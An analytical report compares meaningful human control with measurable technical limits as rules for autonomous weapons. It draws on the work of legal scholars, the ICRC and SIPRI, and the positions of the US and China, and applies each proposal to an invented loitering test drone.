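# Meaningful human control and technical limits as rules for autonomous weapons

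## What are the two kinds of rule, and why does the choice matter?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed how to regulate such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and their proposals fall broadly into two kinds. Some would require meaningful human control, which means that people understand, decide and limit what a weapon does well enough to answer for its effects. Others would limit features that an engineer can measure or list, such as a weapon's weight, range, search area or ability to keep learning after deployment. A treaty could contain both kinds of rule, but they differ in who works out what the law requires and when, which affects how well each kind keeps working as the technology changes.

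### What makes a weapon autonomous

Armed forces divide an attack into steps. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, lists them as finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it, engaging it with force and assessing the effects. Ordinary weapons already automate some of this work. For example, a drone that flies between waypoints by satellite navigation performs part of the finding step without a pilot, but a person still chooses what it attacks. In an autonomous weapon, the machine completes every step. Most of the debate concerns selection and engagement, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, calls the "critical" functions.

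The Israeli Harpy is probably the best existing example. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that stays over an area for a long time and waits for targets to appear. Harpy attacks only radar signatures. Its crew decide where and when to launch it, and it then selects and strikes a radar without anyone's approval. Some air defence systems, such as Phalanx and Patriot, can also fire at incoming threats without human input. Sauer recounts that some states tried early in the Geneva talks to classify systems like Phalanx as merely "automatic", which would have kept them out of the discussion.

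Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, proposed defining a weapon as autonomous if no person has to take affirmative action before it uses lethal force against a specific target. By that definition, she found that several countries already had autonomous weapons in service, including Chinese and Russian sea mines that determine when to release a torpedo and against what. She argued that autonomous weapons cannot be inherently unlawful as a class, because states already use such weapons lawfully and with little criticism. This is a good answer to the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law. It does much less to show that a weapon that searches a town for people would be lawful, because the best-known systems in service attack radars, missiles and ships.

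### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds armed forces whatever weapon they use. Under the duty of distinction, they may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, so they must be able to tell these apart from civilians and civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precautions requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

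Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review whether they could lawfully use a new or modified weapon before they use it. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the duty applies even while a state is studying or developing the weapon. Each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish them. ICRC's *New types of weapons need new forms of governance* (2018) described both these reviews and disarmament treaties as poorly adapted to systems that evolve quickly and cross the traditional classes of weapon.

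The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its drafters intended it as a framework, and states have since added five protocols (Crootof and Ard, 2021, *Structuring Techlaw*). Member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

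Those states held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016. Since 2017 they have worked through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts text for the member states to consider. In September 2026 the group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument.

### Rules and standards

In everyday speech, a duty of human control and a weight limit are both rules, but legal theorists use the word more narrowly and contrast rules with standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or another authority decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what someone has done. A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

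The timing determines who has to work out what the law requires. To set a speed limit, lawmakers must first study the roads and choose a number. A duty to drive reasonably takes less work to write, but every driver then has to predict what a court will accept, and every court has to decide. Kaplow expects people to follow rules more closely than standards because it is easier to find out what a rule requires. Rules become more attractive when the same situation recurs often, since lawmakers can draft a rule once and apply it to many cases.

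In these terms, meaningful human control is a standard, while a ban on autonomous weapons heavier than, say, 20 kilograms would be a parameter-based rule. The comparison with road traffic is limited because a driver who misjudges a reasonable speed may end up before a judge, but the CCW has no court to correct how states interpret the law. In war, commanders and ministry lawyers mostly interpret it for their own side, so the states bound by a standard decide much of what it means. Crootof and Ard observe a similar shift of power in broadly worded technology law, where regulated companies help decide how the law applies to a new device.

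Two other distinctions are easy to confuse with this one. The first is how precise a law is, which Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats separately from when its content is set. Lawmakers can fix a rule in advance as one crude number or as many pages of categories. The second is whether a law names a technology. Crootof and Ard give the example of an ordinance that forbids noise above 50 decibels between ten at night and seven in the morning. It shows that a numerical rule need not be tied to current technology, since it applies equally to a trumpet, a pump or a machine that nobody has invented yet. Conversely, a town that tells leaf blower users to be courteous has written a standard for one technology.

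That observation applies to autonomous weapons because the limits under discussion are of two sorts. A design parameter is a feature of the weapon itself, such as its weight, payload, range or capacity to learn after deployment. An operational limit restricts how armed forces use the weapon, including the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, makes a similar distinction for arms control in general, between structural restrictions on weapons systems and operational limitations on their targets, uses and missions. A one-hour limit on unsupervised searching resembles the decibel ordinance, since it would apply to any autonomous weapon, however it is built. States can also word an operational limit as a standard, for instance by allowing a search to last only as long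 as the commander can foresee its effects.

Sauer doubts that lists of technical criteria can work for autonomous weapons. Almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside how far it depends on human input. Older arms control agreements counted objects such as missiles and tanks, but autonomy is a property of software, and parts of the system may be in different places. Sauer therefore concludes that states need a qualitative norm about the relationship between people and machines. His objection is strongest against using a checklist to separate autonomous weapons from all others. It is weaker against operational limits, which do not depend on what the weapon looks like, although an outsider would find those hard to check too.

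### How a rule becomes obsolete

A rule becomes obsolete when a change in technology makes it fail, which can happen in three ways. The first is that the rule does not cover new dangers, which Crootof and Ard call underinclusion. Their example is the US Audio Home Recording Act. Its drafters did not expect people to listen to music on computers, and they excluded recordings on hard drives. MP3 players copy music to and from hard drives, so the act did not cover them either, and it had lost its practical effect less than six years after it passed.

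A rule can also be overinclusive, meaning that it covers harmless things. US regulations make commercial trucks stop for at least ten hours a day so that the driver can rest. If the rule applied to driverless trucks, the stop would cost money without protecting anyone. Crootof and Ard note that overinclusive rules may also lead manufacturers not to build useful products at all. Officials may stop enforcing a rule that no longer makes sense, or enforce it only when it suits them.

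In the third form, makers design around the rule. The legal scholar Dan Burk uses the term "perverse innovation" for technical work-arounds that comply with the text of a regulation but defeat its purpose. The American company Aereo, for example, built a new broadcasting system to exploit what it took to be a loophole in copyright law, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2014. If a weapons treaty has no court, a loophole in it stays open until states agree on a new reading or a new text. Armed forces can also respond to a rule by switching to other lawful weapons. The military lawyer Charlie Dunlap, whom Crootof and Ard cite, argues that the prohibition on non-lethal chemical weapons has pushed soldiers towards permitted weapons that are more destructive.

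Narrow, technical rules seem the most likely to fail in all three ways, but broadly worded rules can fail in these ways too. Anglo-American property law once held that a landowner's rights extended up to the heavens. The doctrine mentioned no technology, but it assumed that nobody could make practical use of the air, and US courts set it aside after aeroplanes arrived. A standard can also be too vague to mean anything, and it may then remain formally in force for a long time without affecting anyone's conduct.

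Each kind of wording also has political advantages. States that disagree about particular weapons may still agree on a broad aim. Crootof and Ard give the example of meaningful human control, which may allow some consensus even though governments understand the phrase very differently. But states tend to prefer narrow weapons treaties, because they do not want to give up weapons that nobody has yet imagined. Narrow rules are clear, which matters most where someone may go to prison for breaking them. They also stop applying when a new technology replaces the old one, which can be useful if lawmakers acted on poor information but is dangerous if the replacement causes the same harm.

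### Treaties that technology has overtaken

Outdated law is a particular problem for treaties, because they are hard to change. *Change Without Consent* (Crootof, 2016) examines provisions that no longer match what states do, such as the submarine rule in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The rule held submarines to the existing law for attacks on merchant ships, which prohibited sinking a ship without first ensuring the safety of its passengers and crew. A surface warship could do this, but a submarine had little room for survivors and gave up its main protection when it surfaced. In the Second World War, submarines on both sides sank merchant ships without warning.

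The submarine rule contained no number. It failed because its drafters took a humane duty that suited one kind of vessel and applied it by analogy to another with different strengths and weaknesses. Crootof and Ard add that two treaties with this requirement still bind their parties, and that the parties' lawyers have to stretch the text to justify acts that would otherwise violate it.

To tell whether such a rule is obsolete or states have simply broken it, Crootof looks at how other governments react. In the cases she collects, they accept the conflicting conduct rather than criticise it as unlawful. Technology is not always the cause, since her cases include a fisheries agreement and the cession of rights over the Panama Canal. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume*, from the US military academy at West Point, cites a clause of the Fourth Geneva Convention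 that extends its protections in occupied territory for one year after military operations close, which states never put into routine practice. Evidence that a treaty provision has died therefore does not by itself show that its wording was too technical or too vague.

In *Jurisprudential space junk*, Crootof compares such provisions to debris in orbit because they are "theoretically in force but actually simply clutter and confuse" the law around them. She also warns that they encourage the belief that international law is not really law. She thinks non-binding commitments and customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as obligatory, will sometimes suit new technology better than a treaty with many parties.

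States that still choose a treaty will probably have to live with its wording. *Treaty Stasis* explains that even a small change is difficult because once states reopen a text, some of them may try to renegotiate other parts of it. States can't count on replacing the treaty either. *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies* (2022) rates the prospect of new treaties on military technology as very low, largely because some states have far more of the technology than others and so want different things. Meanwhile, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University that analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021, thinks military AI is improving faster than any diplomatic process can follow.

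### A test drone

To compare the proposals on the same facts, this report applies them to an invented weapon, the test drone. It weighs 4 kilograms and flies for 40 minutes. An operator launches it towards an area of 25 square kilometres, which it searches without further instructions. Its software compares its sensor data with a target profile, the stored pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. The test drone's profile is that of a tank. When a vehicle matches the profile, the drone attacks without further input from the operator.

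After the drone enters service, its maker releases a software update that lets it attack people as well as vehicles and keep learning from the data it gathers in the field. The drone still weighs 4 kilograms, flies for 40 minutes and searches 25 square kilometres.

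## What does meaningful human control require?

The operator of the test drone decides to launch it, chooses the area and knows what it will look for, but does not choose the tank it strikes. Accounts of meaningful human control differ on whether that is enough, because they disagree about how much the operator must know, when the decision must be made and whether someone must be able to stop the weapon after launch.

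### Where the phrase comes from

The British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty article on legal review, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. It had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots the year before. Its paper on British government policy, *Killer Robots* (2013), made the ban part of a broader argument for a positive obligation in international law, requiring states to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control.

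The British government maintained that people would always control the operation of its weapons. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) pointed out that its principle of meaningful human control seemed to fit this policy, as long as control meant more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

The 2013 paper set three requirements for meaningful human control. The people who plan an attack need adequate information about the target area, the likely effects and why a particular object has been suggested as a target. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. A year later, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics, proposed a much stricter version. It would require a commander to have full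 awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a means of calling off the attack quickly.

### What the operator has to know and do

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, set out a fuller framework for delegates in Geneva. They started from two premises. It is widely thought unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, does not really exercise control. Four elements follow in their account:

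- The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent enough for an operator to find out what goals or reasoning lay behind its actions.
- The user needs accurate information about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and the setting in which it will operate.
- A person must start the attack while their information is still relevant, and there must be some way to intervene in time.
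- Identifiable people must answer for what happens, and so must the organisations that produced the system.

Roff and Moyes's requirement for timely intervention is more permissive than it first appears. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it could do by accident. The intervention can also come from another system or process as well as from a person, so an automatic fail-safe could count. Their framework spreads control over time, from design and training before a war, through decisions during attacks, to systems of accountability afterwards. They do not say how much of each element is enough, because they regard that as a political decision.

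In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) started from how armed forces already use weapons. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and another computer then steers the missile. Soldiers who enter a building may have a fraction of a second to decide whether someone is a fighter. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot at incoming missiles or rockets under supervision, without anyone pressing a button for each target. Horowitz and Scharre considered the control in all these cases meaningful in some sense.

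Horowitz and Scharre concluded that the operator must make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, and must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Designers must also test the weapon, and armed forces must train its operators, well enough for people to control its use effectively. These conditions don't require that the operator be able to recall the weapon. They rejected the academics' stricter version because people have fought without perfect awareness of the target area, and with weapons they couldn't recall, since at least the invention of the catapult.

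Their method keeps the standard realistic, but it also makes current practice the benchmark. If armed forces gradually get used to less control, a standard based on what they do may weaken too. Roff and Moyes list as an open question how far current practice should shape expectations when control over existing weapons is already limited.

People also disagree about what meaningful human control adds to the law. Horowitz and Scharre describe two views without choosing between them. Some people see it as a way to make sure that weapons comply with the existing law of war. Others treat it as a separate requirement, so that a weapon without it would be illegal even if it distinguished perfectly between soldiers and civilians. The choice matters a lot for a treaty because, on the first view, a weapon that became good enough at following the law of war would need little further human involvement.

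### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven drew on theories of moral responsibility to propose two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its environment that are relevant to those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

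Suppose a commander would hold fire if a tank's crew climbed out with their hands up. A weapon that recognises only the shape of a tank fails the tracking condition, because the surrender matters to the commander but does not change what the weapon does. An operator watching a poor video feed might miss the surrender too, so having a person at the controls does not guarantee tracking. A sufficiently capable machine could in principle satisfy the condition without an operator. Designers can use this account to work out which facts a system has to register, but it is harder to turn into an order that a commander can follow on the day of an attack.

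### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues 2020), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, gives the most practical account. It argues that control is difficult because something in the environment triggers the attack, so the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where. Human control is meant to reduce that uncertainty or compensate for it. The user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place of use, and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack.

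Boulanin and colleagues group control measures into three types. The first restricts the weapon itself, including its target types, where and how long it searches, its destructive effects and the conditions under which it deactivates. The second changes the surroundings. For example, a navy can declare an exclusion zone for civilian ships, and an army can put up fences and warning signs. The third covers how people interact with the machine, for example by supervising it, vetoing an attack or taking back control.

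The measures can partly replace one another. If an enemy may jam the radio link, the user cannot rely on supervision and needs a fail-safe or tighter limits on targets. If the area is hard to observe, fences and warnings are less effective, and the weapon has to be more restricted. No single combination is right, but Boulanin and colleagues reach some firmer conclusions. A weapon for use against people will probably need human supervision in all circumstances, or even a person directly controlling each use of force, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment and then becomes protected. A weapon that attacks only objects might do without supervision in a few narrow cases, if limits on the weapon and its surroundings keep civilians safe. Decisions made earlier, such as during design or testing, cannot replace control when the weapon is used.

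Supervision also takes more people than one might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_h is the number of humans, N_v the number of vehicles and N_p the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people. Ten such drones would need 21, which would remove much of the personnel saving that attracts armed forces to autonomy. Murphy and Burke argue that one operator cannot watch the targets, the surroundings and the machine at once.

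### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, try to say how much control each kind of weapon needs. They start with three jobs that only people can do. People have to catch mistakes that the machine's safeguards miss, such as a vision system identifying a school bus as an ostrich. They have to be in a position to bear criminal responsibility if an attack breaks the law. And humans, rather than machines, have to make the decisions that affect people's lives, out of respect for human dignity.

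Amoroso and Tamburrini then adapt a scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, with less human control at each step:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
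5. A program selects and attacks targets on the basis of its mission goals, without further human involvement.

The first two levels would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call bridge rules and write as "if-then" statements about what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Level four would be enough for a system that only defends against objects such as incoming shells and operates in a sufficiently structured setting. A weapon that attacks people or crewed vehicles could operate at level three in a place without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas. A weapon's ability to learn, swarm or loiter would be a reason to require more human control.

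Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level five unless the area and time are so narrow that the operator is effectively making the targeting decision. They would accept a salvo of missiles fired at a specific line of tanks, because the operator clearly chose the tanks. They would not accept the British Brimstone missile in the mode where it searches a "kill box" for targets. They note that an earlier Brimstone could operate only in its autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missiles modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

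This account combines the two kinds of law that the report compares. Meaningful human control is the general standard, while the default and the exceptions are rules whose content states would settle in advance. The default has the advantage of covering unforeseen weapons, which would fall under the strict levels until states agreed otherwise. But a harmless defensive system would also stay under those levels until states agreed, and under the CCW's consensus rule, one government could block that agreement indefinitely.

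The Dutch government has defended almost the opposite position, a "wider loop" approach in which commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may work for fixed targets that planners already know, but they object that it leaves a loitering weapon unrestrained after launch, when civilians may move into the area.

### The American wording

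Five months before Article 36's paper, the U.S. Department of Defense adopted its own wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), its directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment over the use of force. The department amended the directive in 2017 and reissued it in January 2023 as *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, keeping the phrase.

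Judgement and control are not quite the same. An operator exercises judgement by deciding to launch a weapon, even if they can't affect it afterwards. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) describes control as the mechanism that carries human judgement into the machine's operation, which is why the organisation treats control as the main issue. The two terms differ less in practice than in wording. Horowitz and Scharre list requirements in the 2012 directive that would serve either one, including realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, limits on operating time, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and training.

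The term "appropriate" is deliberately open. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it flexible because no fixed level of judgement suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the reissued directive for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities in the old one.

It is also unclear how long the 2023 text will remain in force, or whether it still is. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires the Pentagon to update the directive (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The memorandum set a 90-day deadline, which fell in early September, and according to Small Wars Journal it also requires an annual review. A week after the signing, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would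 reduce the risks of a rapid update if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement.

The Pentagon could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but require less by shortening the tests behind it. A national policy is easier to weaken this way than a treaty, but a treaty standard that each government interprets for itself has a similar problem.

### Why the standard might outlast the technology

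A duty of human control applies to people, and lawmakers can write it without listing devices. Article 36 calls writing such a duty a very different task from defining a technology. States can ask whether a person understood the target, the weapon and the place, whatever sensor or software the weapon uses. Sauer's call for a qualitative norm fits this view. Boulanin and colleagues expect their measures to suit current and future weapons, and advise states to write obligations for people instead of prescribing technological fixes.

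A duty of human control lets states put less weight on the definition of autonomous weapons, because the amount of control a weapon needs can vary within the category. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a British definition that covered only systems able to understand higher-level intent. No weapon can yet do this, so a treaty with that definition would have regulated no existing weapon. The American definition, which is based on selecting and engaging targets, covers the Harpy, Israel's Iron Dome missile defence and arguably landmines. A treaty that banned everything under it would prohibit defensive systems that hardly anyone objects to. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats disagreement over the term as a current problem in American policy too.

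The duty also covers systems whose parts are in different places. Article 36 argues that if an army connected a pilot-controlled drone to a separate computer that issues targeting instructions, the state would have to review the whole system again, because people would control it differently even though the drone is physically the same.

All this protects the standard well against missing new dangers, but not against every kind of obsolescence, because a description of what people must do can contain assumptions about machines. The academics' demand for a way to call off every attack can be met only if the weapon has a working radio link. A requirement to approve each target can be met only if there is time, which a ship under attack by many missiles at once does not have. The submarine rule of 1930, also a duty on people, failed because of a similar assumption. The more exactly an account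 defines control, the more it depends on the weapons its writers had in mind. Amoroso and Tamburrini deal with this by allowing exceptions, but they also warn that ever faster weapons could reduce supervision to a formality.

### The charge of vagueness

A standard that avoids these assumptions by staying general may require very little. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase "risks being only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". It would appear to settle the argument while only moving it to the word "meaningful". Crootof similarly argued in a 2016 essay, *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, that the idea had gained support quickly although nobody knew what it meant in practice. She proposed treating existing humanitarian law as a minimum, so that no reading of the phrase could weaken the protection civilians already have.

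The vagueness is partly intentional. Article 36 describes the phrase as a placeholder for the view that some human control is necessary. Like Crootof and Ard, Amoroso and Tamburrini find the ambiguity diplomatically useful, but Amoroso and Tamburrini add that agreement ends when discussion turns to what the phrase requires. One state can support the phrase in Geneva and hold the Dutch view that planning is enough, while another supports it and insists that a person approve every target.

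In April 2026 an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists proposed replacing "meaningful" with "mindful". A new adjective can change the emphasis. "Meaningful", as Article 36 notes, arguably brings in concerns about human dignity, while "sufficient" suggests a minimum. But the organisation also concedes that none of these words settles how much control is enough, and neither would "mindful".

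The usual reply is that the law of war already depends on terms like this. The proportionality rule sets no figure for "excessive" harm, yet military lawyers apply it every day. Manuals, training, legal advice and occasional judgments have clarified what it means. When the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003, for example, the trial judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers elsewhere can ask the same question.

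This reply shows that a vague term can work, but proportionality had some advantages. It specifies what a commander must compare, civilian harm and military advantage, whereas "meaningful" specifies neither a comparison nor a purpose. The treaty text also dates from 1977, so the tribunal could draw on a quarter of a century of practice, and software can change many times in that period. Case law also develops only if someone brings cases, and most decisions about autonomous weapons will be made inside ministries and never reach a judge.

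Legislators can define what human control requires faster. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June 2026. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and spells out what it involves. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. Engineers can test these requirements. But if other countries write different lists, the shared phrase will mean something different in each country. Amoroso and Tamburrini see the same risk in leaving the matter to national legal reviews, because criteria can differ between states, or within one state from year to year.

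### The test drone under the standard

Horowitz and Scharre's components are the easiest to meet for the test drone before its update. If the operator has good reason to think enemy tanks are in the area, knows how well the software recognises them and can judge the danger to civilians, the launch is an informed decision. The drone doesn't need a recall function, which many guided missiles also lack.

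For Boulanin and colleagues, the control required depends on where the operator sends the drone. A tank is unmistakably a military object, which counts in the drone's favour. In empty desert, or an area that civilians have left, limits on its target, area and flight time might be enough without supervision. Near a village, the operator would probably have to shorten the search, shrink the area or watch the drone throughout. The tracking condition gives a similar result. The drone cannot detect a surrendering crew or a family sheltering beside the tank, so it can track the commander's reasons only where neither situation will arise.

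Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow the drone even in the desert. It operates at level five and searches an area like the Brimstone's kill box, but it can also loiter. A tank has people inside, so their exception for places without civilians would still require a person to approve the target. The operator could do this by checking each match over a video link, but the drone would then no longer be autonomous.

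Article 36's original wording could support either answer, depending on what counts as an individual attack. If the launch is the attack, the operator has taken positive action and may well have adequate information. If each strike is a separate attack, the operator does not know why the drone has chosen a particular vehicle. Article 36 has warned that autonomy will encourage governments to stretch the meaning of "attack", which would weaken the requirement for human control.

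The accounts agree more closely after the update, when the drone can attack people and keep learning in the field. Boulanin and colleagues would now expect human supervision wherever it flies, or a person in direct control of its targeting. Its sensors would have to distinguish fighting soldiers from wounded ones, and a soldier's condition can change during a single flight. Roff and Moyes ask for predictable technology and a user who understands it, and learning makes both harder to achieve. The operator may be launching an untested version of the software that differs from the one they trained on. Horowitz and Scharre do not rule out learning, but it is hard to see how the operator could make an informed decision without knowing what the drone has learnt since its last test.

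The update should also lead to a new review of the drone. Article 36 argues that software changes call for a further legal review because they can fundamentally alter how people control a weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms change substantially. A duty of control therefore covers the updated drone even though its weight, flight time and search area have not changed. The original drone is a harder case because two states could both require meaningful human control and still reach different answers. A state that adopted Horowitz and Scharre's components could field the drone, but one that adopted Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels could not.

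## What technical limits have been proposed for autonomous weapons?

If a treaty capped unsupervised searches at, say, 10 square kilometres, both states would conclude that the test drone exceeds the limit, because it searches 25. The main appeal of technical limits is that governments have less room to interpret a number in their own favour. Engineers can also build the number into the weapon, for example as a boundary in the navigation software, a timer that switches the drone off or a counter that disarms it after one attack.

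General duties give designers much less guidance than technical limits do. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that almost all the requirements in a recent US political declaration on autonomous weapons "apply equally well to the manufacture and sale of sandwiches". In *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air University paper, Cook calls meaningful human control useless and potentially harmful until someone refines what it means in practice. Cook recommends a test based on time, geography and discernment.

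Some proposed technical limits are much less exact than a timer, and manufacturers have ways around each of them.

### Numbered levels of autonomy

The best-known scale of this kind is for cars. Sauer notes that the Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation in six levels, the highest of which is full autonomy. *For a Meaningful AI*, a French report published by AI for Humanity, suggested a similar scale for weapons. The scale was meant mainly to educate, and would have excluded remotely operated systems, missile defences and torpedoes from the debate. According to the report, a weapon equivalent to the top level for cars, able to adapt to any situation as a person would, was still a long way off. A treaty that banned only that level would cover no existing weapon, which was also the flaw in the old British definition.

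A level of autonomy, used as a legal test, measures how much of a task a machine performs without a person. The danger is that people let machines decide to use force. Amoroso and Tamburrini use their five levels to specify how much control each kind of weapon needs. A treaty could also ban everything above a certain level, but choosing that level would be difficult. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (2020) sets out a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At one level, the computer acts only after the operator approves. At the next, the computer acts unless the operator refuses within a limited time. The scale does not specify how long that should be, so a manufacturer could allow half a second and still claim that level rather than a higher one. A manufacturer could also sell a weapon that waits for approval and offer a software update that removes the wait.

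A single number for autonomy also leaves out which part of the attack the machine carries out. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat autonomy as a sliding scale and argue that a definition should state both the level and the functions it applies to. They worry much less about a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified than about one that finds the target itself. The setting matters too. Sauer would regard a frigate's defences as under human control if they fired at incoming missiles on their own for short periods in open sea, but he would want a person to trigger every shell from an AI-enabled tank gun in a city. Yet existing scales rate a system by its design, according to *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024), which also cites a 2013 argument that discrete levels are meaningless at best and dangerous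 at worst.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no accepted benchmark for deciding objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous, so states would have to agree on a scale before they could agree on a limit. Even a good scale might miss an important change in the test drone. The drone selects and attacks targets on its own both before and after its update, so its autonomy level would probably stay the same even though it now attacks people.

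### China's five features

In 2016 *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* listed levels of autonomy, and criteria for determining them, among the core questions of definition. Two years later China proposed a list of features instead, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* reproduces. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used nearly the same list to describe "unacceptable" weapons:

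- Lethality: the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- Autonomy: no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: the weapon learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond what people expect.

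The paper suggests that states could prohibit weapons with all five features, following the example of the CCW protocol on blinding lasers. Each country would choose its own measures to regulate the rest.

China's list is aimed at a machine that nobody can stop, that kills anyone it meets and that changes in ways its makers did not foresee. The list resembles a parameter-based rule because a lawyer could go through it item by item, but only the payload is easy to measure, and China gives no figure for it. The paper calls for more specific criteria on autonomy and evolution.

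A manufacturer could easily avoid the ban by removing one of the five features. A weapon with a working stop command would fall outside it. So would a weapon with a target profile, since one that targets only tanks does not kill regardless of target. A weapon that did meet the fourth condition would already be unlawful under IHL, so the ban would add little to existing law. Gerald Mako notes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China kept the requirement for all five features through the 2025 talks. In his view, the requirement leaves a wide range of weapons outside the ban, many of which China is developing.

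China's conduct in 2018 supports a sceptical reading. That April, its delegation called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons but stressed that the ban would cover only their use. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a competition to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

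States could not fix the list just by changing "all" to "any", because lethality alone would then make almost every weapon unacceptable. They would have to choose combinations, such as autonomy together with evolution, which would reopen the disagreement about what those words mean.

The updated test drone would fall outside the ban because it still compares what it sees with target profiles. China describes acceptable weapons as always under human control and says people must be able to suspend them at any time. If the drone has no stop command, it would be neither banned nor acceptable, and the paper does not explain what should happen to it.

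### Bans on learning after deployment

Learning is a more precise target for a ban than evolution in general. Most machine-learning software learns during development, and the manufacturer then freezes it before use. A ban on learning after deployment would require it to stay frozen. The concern is that a commander could launch a weapon that no longer behaves as it did in testing. *Banning autonomous weapons* adds that a learning algorithm could override restrictions in its original programming.

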